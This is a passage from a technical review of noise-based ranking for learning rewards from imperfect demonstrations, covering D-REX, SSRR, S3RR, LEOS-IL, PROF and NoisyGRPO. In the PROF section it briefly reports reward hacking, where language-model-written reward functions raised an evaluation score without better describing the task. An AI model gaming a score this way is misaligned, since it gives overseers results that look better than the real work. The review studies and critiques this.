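|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 3 or 1 demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 network layers | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Random actions (SSRR with Noisy-AIRL) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |
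| Best demonstration | – | 1,246 | – | 1,559 |

The HalfCheetah return of 8,022 is more than six times that of the best demonstration and 181% above SSRR's. (Chen and colleagues put the advantage over SSRR at 415%, but they got this figure by expressing both returns as percentages of the best demonstration's and subtracting one from the other.) However, the return comes from a single policy chosen with the help of the true reward, and results on HalfCheetah had varied by thousands of points between runs of similar methods.

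On Ant, all three kinds of handicap led to policies that scored about 61% of the best demonstration. The three returns were just under 1,000 and within 12 points of each other. Since Ant gives 1 point per step for staying in a healthy position, the policies may have learned to stand still. The lower reward correlations, which Chen and colleagues suspect, can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation of 0.941 led to a policy no better than a correlation of 0.741 did.

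The new ordering can also be wrong. AIRL did well at $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=100$ but acted randomly at $\lambda=10$, so the policy S3RR ranked worst was better than the one it ranked second worst. In one respect this risk is greater than with added noise, because each S3RR level comes from a separate training run, and one unlucky run can put a level out of order. With added noise, a small increase in ε changes a fixed policy only slightly.

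The fitted curve offers little protection against that. S3RR has only four or five levels, compared with SSRR's 21, so the curve has few points over which to average out errors. Adding levels would help, but each requires another run of AIRL. Chen and colleagues suggest training one classifier across all the runs, so that it learns to score policies of varying quality. They conclude that probably no single way of weakening a policy suits every task.

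S3RR avoids the objection that random actions often miss the important moments, because a handicapped policy is worse throughout the task. But none of the three handicaps makes a cheetah run backwards, the team's own example of behaviour worse than random.

### Inferring who is skilled

Pan and colleagues add no noise and drop the assumption that noise makes a policy worse. Their method, LEOS-IL (latent expertise and optimality scoring based imitation learning), works on recordings from several demonstrators. It assumes that each demonstrator's data mixes steps from one good policy with steps from one bad policy, in unknown proportions. The bad policy can have any consistent pattern of mistakes.

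The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. Suppose Ann and Bob recorded equal amounts of data, and 90% of Ann's steps and 10% of Bob's are good. A good step then came from Ann with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, so the prediction indicates whether the step was good. If only 15% of Ann's steps and 5% of Bob's are good, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.47, which still differ. If Ann and Bob are equally skilled, both probabilities are 0.5 and the prediction carries no information about quality.

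In practice, nobody knows what proportion of each demonstrator's steps are good. LEOS-IL starts with random guesses, trains a scoring network consistent with them, counts the share of each demonstrator's steps that the network scores as good, and repeats with these shares as the new guesses. If the shares are nearly equal for all demonstrators, it starts again. An expert then judges up to five steps to determine which group is good, and LEOS-IL reverses all the labels if most of those checked are wrong. Pan and colleagues found that one judgement worked about as well as five, but five are safer when demonstrators are poor. In the hardest version of the Ant task, the network classified about 90% of steps correctly, so checking a single random step would wrongly reverse all the labels about 10% of the time, while using the majority of five would do so less than 1% of the time.

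Reinforcement learning then uses the score as its reward, and the network keeps training alongside the policy. The network learns to give the policy's own behaviour low scores and repeatedly selects the best-scoring demonstrated steps as its examples of good behaviour. Updating the reward during training addresses a weakness of D-REX and SSRR, whose rewards stay fixed while the policy moves into unfamiliar states. Aux-AIRL also updates its reward during training.

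Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with six artificial demonstrators each. In one test, the share of good steps ranged from 10% to 90%, and in the other from 5% to 15%. The table shows average true returns:

| Robot | Good policy in the data | Data, 10–90% good | LEOS-IL | Data, 5–15% good | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 4,016 | 6,085 | 1,816 | 5,932 |
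| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 9,989 | 8,751 | 5,222 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 191 | 305 | 71 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 3,097 | 3,959 | 1,063 | 2,962 |

In the first test, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as every other method that had to learn from the mixed data. In the second, only 43% to 79% of the steps the network first picked as good were actually good, depending on the robot. Updating the network during practice raised this to between 88% and 99.9%. On Ant, removing the repeated selection of good steps cut the return from 5,932 to 3,316.

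These results are strong for such poor data, but LEOS-IL solves a different problem from D-REX. It is designed to recover the best behaviour already in the recordings, and no policy in the table surpassed the good policy that supplied part of the data. On HalfCheetah in the first test, the result was below the data's average. D-REX needs only one demonstrator and is meant to outperform that demonstrator.

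The tests also gave the method advantages that it might lack in practice. The artificial data exactly matched its assumption of one good policy and one bad policy, whereas real people make different mistakes. The classifier would treat a mistake that everyone makes, such as always grasping a cup too close to the rim, as part of the good policy. The team also used the true share of good data to set how many steps to pick as good. On Ant in the second test, picking 20% instead of the correct 10% cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757, while picking 5% made almost no difference, so a low guess is safer than a high one.

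Pan and colleagues argue in words that their method is more flexible than D-REX, but they did not run D-REX on these tasks.

### Declaring how bad each demonstrator is

*Feasible reward sets* replace the ranking with a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. For demonstrator $k$, someone declares a number $b_k$, and the method keeps only those rewards $R$ for which

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_k)\le b_k$$

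where $J_R(\pi)$ is the discounted return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every demonstrator adds a constraint, and the method keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them.

For example, a task might offer a single choice between action A, with reward $r$, and action B, with reward $1-r$. If the true value of $r$ is 1, A is right, and a demonstrator who chooses A 80% of the time earns on average 0.2 less than the best possible reward. Declaring 0.2 as the limit on this shortfall rules out every $r$ below 0.375, because B would then be so much better than A that the shortfall would exceed 0.2. A limit of 0.05 for a second demonstrator, who chooses A 95% of the time, rules out every $r$ below 0.474.

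The constraints still permit $r=0.5$, which rewards both actions equally and so gives no reason to prefer either. The method therefore picks the permitted reward that puts the demonstrators furthest above a much worse baseline, such as a uniformly random policy. In the example, this reward is $r=1$. The baseline is equivalent to D-REX's ε = 1, so the method still uses one noise comparison. This comparison requires the demonstrators to be better than random on average, but assumes nothing about intermediate noise levels.

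*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* tests this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knows how to act at only some of the portals. It measures the shortfall between the return of truly optimal behaviour and the best possible return, both under the learned reward, so 0 is perfect. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the shortfall from 0.428 to 0.002 for the paper's method and from 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy IRL. When each demonstrator knew a single, different portal, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for the paper's method and from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy IRL.

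The second result is especially relevant to rankings because twenty specialists of similar overall quality have no useful order from worst to best, but their combined data cover the whole task.

A larger experiment trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each operate only one of five tools. The model ranked the fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

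The paper also proves that correct rankings can lead to a completely wrong reward. Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, and only A has any value. One demonstrator always chooses A, two choose A 5% of the time and B otherwise, and one always chooses C. The training data contain three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the one who always chooses C. If rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, putting all the reward on A gives a total pairwise loss of 1.65. Putting it all on B gives a lower loss of 1.35, so training favors B, which is worthless but appears in two of the three winning demonstrations.

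The paper applies this result to D-REX because D-REX uses the same loss. But the example omits the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones. With those two pairs included, the loss is 2.30 for A and 3.90 for B, so minimizing it selects the right action. The Atari version of D-REX compares all pairs of noise levels and would include them. The robot version discards pairs with similar noise levels, so it is more likely to miss such comparisons.

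Other labels can outweigh a wrong one in D-REX, but a declared limit that is too strict excludes the true reward altogether. If nobody knows the limits, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, which again requires some way to measure performance. The paper gives no experimental figures for a ranking method, stating only that one did worse than both other methods on the grid, where the data had no strict order.

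### Checking a ranking before using it

Before replacing the noise ranking, a user can check whether it is wrong. Brown and colleagues did so by plotting true returns at each noise level. If the true reward is unavailable, the user can substitute a rough score, such as the distance a robot covers or the number of steps it completes. If no such score is available, a person can compare rollouts without knowing their noise levels.

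A few rollouts per noise level are enough to expose the worst faults. If the clone does no better at its lowest noise level than at ε = 1, the noise levels give no useful ranking, and the clone needs more demonstrations or a better set of actions. If a middle level beats the lowest one, the clone may be getting stuck, and starting at a small positive noise level may fix it. If the highest levels all perform equally badly, the user can drop some of them.

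The stuck clone would score zero on all five rollouts at ε = 0, and the chance that it would also do so on five at ε = 0.25 is only 0.2%. Smaller differences take far more rollouts to confirm. The clone's average return is 0.54 at ε = 0.25 and 0.47 at ε = 0.5, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 160 rollouts per level. The user would then have more scored rollouts than D-REX normally trains on, and could rank them by score instead.

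Tests of robot policies face the same problem. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), if two policies' success rates differ by 18 percentage points over 20 trials each, the apparently worse policy still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being better. Graded scores can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. In one of the survey's examples, establishing a difference takes 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score.

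The user can also save trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test of this kind for pass-or-fail results, and Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to graded scores between 0 and 1. Their test starts with an evidence value of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies this value by

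$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two policies' scores, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier trials only. If the value reaches 20, the test declares the new policy better, with at most a 5% risk of doing so when it isn't. For a noise ranking, the less noisy clone takes the place of the new policy. If it scored 0.3 higher every time and $\xi$ were 1, the test would stop after 12 pairs. Real scores vary, so it would usually take longer, but Snyder and colleagues needed up to 70% fewer trials than with tests that fix the number in advance.

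Human comparisons don't require a score. Someone choosing at random would prefer the less noisy rollout in all five of five pairs about 3% of the time. Some pairs should be snippets, cut exactly as the training program cuts them, because whole rollouts can be in the right order while their snippets are in the wrong order.

Software that searches for suspicious labels is a less reliable substitute. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment with wrong labels concentrated in pairs of trajectories with very different actions. A noise ranking could plausibly produce this pattern, since noise changes the actions directly. On HalfCheetah, these errors were harder to detect than random ones when 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. On a simulated four-legged robot, they were harder to detect at 10% but not at higher rates.

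Checking the order can't reveal that a correct ranking is misleading, as with the robot that grasps cups too close to the rim. Someone has to watch the trained policy to discover that the learned reward favours the bad grasp.

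## Do noise labels work outside cloned policies?

Two methods from 2025 keep the idea that noisier is worse but add the noise somewhere other than a cloned policy's actions. To choose among reward functions written by a language model, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, perturb the record of an expert's run. To train a model that answers questions about pictures, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *NoisyGRPO*, add noise to the pictures. Both report good results, but neither result is a test of D-REX, because the noise works differently in each method:

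| | D-REX | PROF | NoisyGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the noise changes | The clone's actions | Recorded observations and actions | The picture |
| When it is added | Throughout the run | After the run has ended | Before the answer begins |
| Behaviour at the highest noise level | Random actions | Unchanged, with a slightly inaccurate record | Guessing from the question |
| Other evidence of quality | None | A task description and an expert's run | Whether the answer is correct |

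When D-REX replaces an action at step 300, the robot reaches a different state at step 301, which affects every later step. Noise that PROF adds at step 300 doesn't change what the robot did at step 301. Independent errors of size σ also partly cancel, so their sum over $T$ steps is only about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. In NoisyGRPO, misreading the picture can spoil a whole answer, but the model still generates every word itself.

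### Choosing a reward function with noisy records

PROF is for *offline* learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recordings and can't practise in the environment. One recording is an expert trajectory, and the others are of unknown quality. A language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) writes five reward functions in Python from a description of the task and the robot's sensors. PROF scores them, then prompts the model to explain why the best one beats the worst and to write five revised versions. After one or two such rounds, the highest-scoring function supplies the rewards for offline reinforcement learning.

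The score has to work without true rewards. For a candidate reward $R$ and an expert trajectory $\tau_e$, PROF first sets a threshold 1% above the expert's return:

$$\lambda = R(\tau_e)+0.01\,|R(\tau_e)|$$

It then makes 10,000 noisy copies of the expert trajectory by adding Gaussian noise to the observations and actions. The noise has 5% of the standard deviation that those quantities have over the trajectory. The *dominance score* is

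$$S=\tfrac12\left(\text{share of unlabelled returns}\le\lambda\;+\;\text{share of noisy-copy returns}<\lambda\right)$$

Suppose there are five trajectories: the expert's, two unlabelled ones and two noisy copies. Four candidate rewards might give these returns:

| Candidate reward | Expert | Unlabelled | Noisy copies | Threshold | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance run forwards | 100 | 60, 95 | 99.9, 100.1 | 101 | ½(1 + 1) = 1 |
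| Distance run backwards | −100 | −60, −95 | −99.9, −100.1 | −99 | ½(0 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Amount of jerking | 20 | 15, 30 | 21, 22 | 20.2 | ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25 |
| +1 per step | 100 | 70, 100 | 100, 100 | 101 | ½(1 + 1) = 1 |

The unlabelled trajectories expose the reward for running backwards, but the noisy copies don't. This would also happen at a realistic scale. Suppose an expert runs for 1,000 steps at an average speed of 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the recorded speed is then 0.05 per step, or about 1.6 over the whole run. If the reward is the speed, the expert's return is 5,000 and the 1% tolerance puts the threshold 50 points higher, so almost every noisy copy falls below it. The same is true if the reward is minus the speed. Without the tolerance, about half the copies would score higher than the expert under either reward, because the errors raise a reading as often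 as they lower it.

The noisy copies are better for detecting rewards that favor jerky movement, because noise makes successive readings fluctuate. But they can't detect a reward that ignores the readings. For example, a constant +1 per step gets a perfect dominance score whenever no unlabelled trajectory is more than 1% longer than the expert's. A language model asked to write a reward for running is unlikely to propose this, but the score wouldn't reject it.

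### The final transition

Sun and colleagues leave the last transition of each noisy copy unperturbed, because it often shows whether the robot reached its goal. For example, one reward that the language model wrote for opening a door adds a bonus once the hinge angle reaches 1.57 radians. An error of −0.04 would turn a recorded final angle of 1.60 from a success into a failure, and an error of +0.03 would turn 1.55 from a failure into a success. The noise doesn't change the door's actual position, so ranking the altered record by its apparent outcome would be a mistake. D-REX doesn't have this problem, because when a noisy rollout ends with the door open, the robot really did open it.

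Protecting one transition doesn't solve the problem for rewards given earlier. The door reward gives a bonus at every step where the door is open and a sensor flag equals exactly 1. With Gaussian noise added, the flag will practically never equal exactly 1, so the noisy copies lose the bonus at every perturbed step, even when the door is open. They rank below the expert, as intended, but because the noise changed the flag, regardless of how well the robot opened the door.

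### What PROF's results show

Sun and colleagues tested PROF on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data, using the offline algorithm implicit Q-learning (IQL). On this benchmark's scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level. The strongest rival, SEABO, rewards each recorded step for being close to something the expert did. The table gives average scores per dataset:

| Tasks | Datasets | True reward | SEABO | PROF |
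|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and walking robots | 9 | 76.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 63.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Robot hand | 8 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

PROF did better than the true reward in all three groups and was about level with SEABO. (The paper's figure of a 102% average improvement over the true reward on the hand tasks is misleading. One task that rose from 0.1 to 0.5 counts as a 400% improvement.)

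These results don't show that the noisy copies helped. Sun and colleagues never removed them from the score or compared the chosen reward with one picked at random from the same batch. Much of the knowledge also came from the prompt. The HalfCheetah description, for instance, states that moving forward earns a positive reward and moving backward a negative one, so even a candidate picked at random was likely to be sensible.

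Offline benchmark results also call for caution, because a policy can score well even when it's trained on wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several offline algorithms, including IQL, on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. On many D4RL datasets, the policies were still good. Offline algorithms avoid behaviour that the recordings don't cover, so if the recordings mostly show sensible behaviour, staying close to them can be enough. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a check, but Sun and colleagues didn't do this.

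One PROF baseline comes close to such a check, though. It gives all the unlabelled data the same minimal reward, and it averaged 55.0 on the running and walking robots, against 80.5 for PROF. The choice of reward therefore probably mattered on these tasks, whether or not the noisy copies contributed to it.

The best direct evidence about the dominance score is unfavourable. PROF keeps every candidate it has scored, so the highest score can't fall as the number of revision rounds increases. The true performance did fall:

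| Revision rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 23 datasets | 52.8 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 53.7 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, meaning that later candidates raised the score without describing the task better. On one maze dataset, the winner of the third round added a random number to the reward for moving towards the goal, and performance dropped from 75.8 to 71.0. On a walking robot, the winner penalised changes in the height and angle of the torso. Noise in the record makes both readings jump, so this penalty lowers the noisy copies' returns even if it doesn't improve the robot's walking. This may explain the candidate's higher score, but the paper doesn't report the two halves of the score separately.

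The main results use the number of rounds that worked best for each group of tasks. A user without true rewards could not find that number.

### Noise as a prior on answer quality

NoisyGRPO builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. For each question, the model writes several answers and a program gives each one a reward. GRPO *normalises* the rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

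NoisyGRPO has the model write four answers to each question, each from a separate copy of the picture. It picks each copy's noise level $n$ at random between 0 (clean) and 1 (almost pure static). The reward depends mainly on correctness. For open-ended questions, which make up most of the training data, a separate model measures how similar the answer is to a reference answer. Training then adjusts how likely the model is to give each answer when it sees the *clean* picture.

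Qiu and colleagues treat the quality of an answer as an unknown number with two sources of evidence. The prior, before anyone checks the answer, is that quality is higher when the picture was clearer. The reward is then an imperfect measurement of the same quality. Let $p_i$ be the normalised value of $1-n_i$ and $s_i$ the normalised reward. If both have normally distributed errors, the best estimate of quality is a weighted average:

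$$q_i=(1-w)\,s_i+w\,p_i,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the uncertainty of the reward, fixed at 0.1, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the uncertainty of the prior. The latter depends on $v$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards before normalising:

$$\sigma_n^2=\frac{0.01}{0.01+v^2}$$

The more the rewards differ within a group, the more weight the noise level gets. The reasoning is that noise and correctness are related, so a wide spread of rewards suggests that the noise made a difference. But the formula doesn't check whether the rewards actually fell as the noise rose. Suppose that two of four answers are right, with a reward of 1, and that they happen to be these:

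| Noise level | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Prior $p_i$ | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Reward $s_i$ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Estimated quality $q_i$ | 0.69 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.69 |

The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, so $\sigma_n^2\approx0.038$ and the noise level gets 72% of the weight. A wrong answer gets the highest estimate and a right one gets the lowest. Training would encourage the wrong answer because the model was shown a clearer picture when writing it.

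If all four answers are wrong, the weight on noise drops to 9%, but all four get the same reward. NoisyGRPO normalises the estimates again at the end, which stretches the small differences due to noise to full size. The noise level alone then determines which wrong answers training encourages. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is an advantage over plain GRPO because answers to clearer pictures probably contain better reasoning. They give examples of this but don't measure it.

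### Does noise predict correctness?

Qiu and colleagues checked whether answers got worse as the noise increased. In the raw data, correctness fell with more noise only up to a noise level of about 0.3. A plausible reason is that the picture was unreadable beyond that point, so further noise made no difference. Performance under random actions can level off in the same way.

After they normalised correctness within each group of answers to the same question, the relation reappeared across the whole range. They attribute the difference to the questions' varying difficulty and sensitivity to noise. Difficulty alone doesn't fully explain it. Because the noise levels were random, hard questions should have been about equally common at every level, which would blur the raw trend but not remove it.

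Normalising also changes how much each question counts. Suppose that on three questions, the less noisy answer gets a similarity reward of 0.72 and the noisier one 0.70, while on a fourth they get 0 and 1. The raw averages are 0.54 with less noise and 0.78 with more, so noise seems to help. Normalising gives the better answer in each pair +1 and the other −1, so the averages become +0.5 with less noise and −0.5 with more. A difference of 0.02 in text similarity now counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The normalised relation is the relevant one for NoisyGRPO, which trains on normalised rewards, but it is weaker evidence that noise makes answers substantially worse.

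### Gains with and without noise labels

NoisyGRPO improved on plain GRPO for both sizes of the model that Qiu and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | GRPO, 3B | NoisyGRPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | NoisyGRPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (general ability) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| MME-CoT (quality of reasoning) | 36.2 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (real-world pictures) | 40.8 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
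| AMBER (hallucination rate, lower is better) | 44.6 | 44.3 | 28.9 | 23.9 |

The MMStar gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team used that benchmark to choose the method's settings. On MMStar's coarse perception questions, which don't depend on fine visual detail, both models did slightly worse than before any training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the noise doesn't hide the information needed to answer these questions. If so, the noise level is a misleading guide to quality here.

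Unlike the PROF study, this one tested the noise labels directly. When the team added noise to the pictures but ignored the noise level in training, the 3B model did worse on MMStar than with plain GRPO. It did best with the full method, so the labels helped, at least when the noise ranged up to static.

But they may have helped for a different reason than the one Qiu and colleagues propose. An answer to a picture full of static is a poor example of how to respond to a clean picture, even if the answer is correct. Giving such answers less credit could stabilise training whether or not noise is a good measure of quality.

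*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that noisy pictures can improve training without labels that assume noisier answers are worse. The method takes half its answers from clean pictures and half from moderately noisy ones, reduces the noise as training goes on, and judges every answer by its reward alone. With 2,100 geometry problems, the 7B model trained this way scored 53.2 on MathVerse, a test of visual mathematics, compared with 50.8 under plain GRPO. On HallusionBench, a test of visual perception, it scored 72.1, compared with 69.8. Liu and colleagues credit the greater variety of answers, which gives the model more to learn from.
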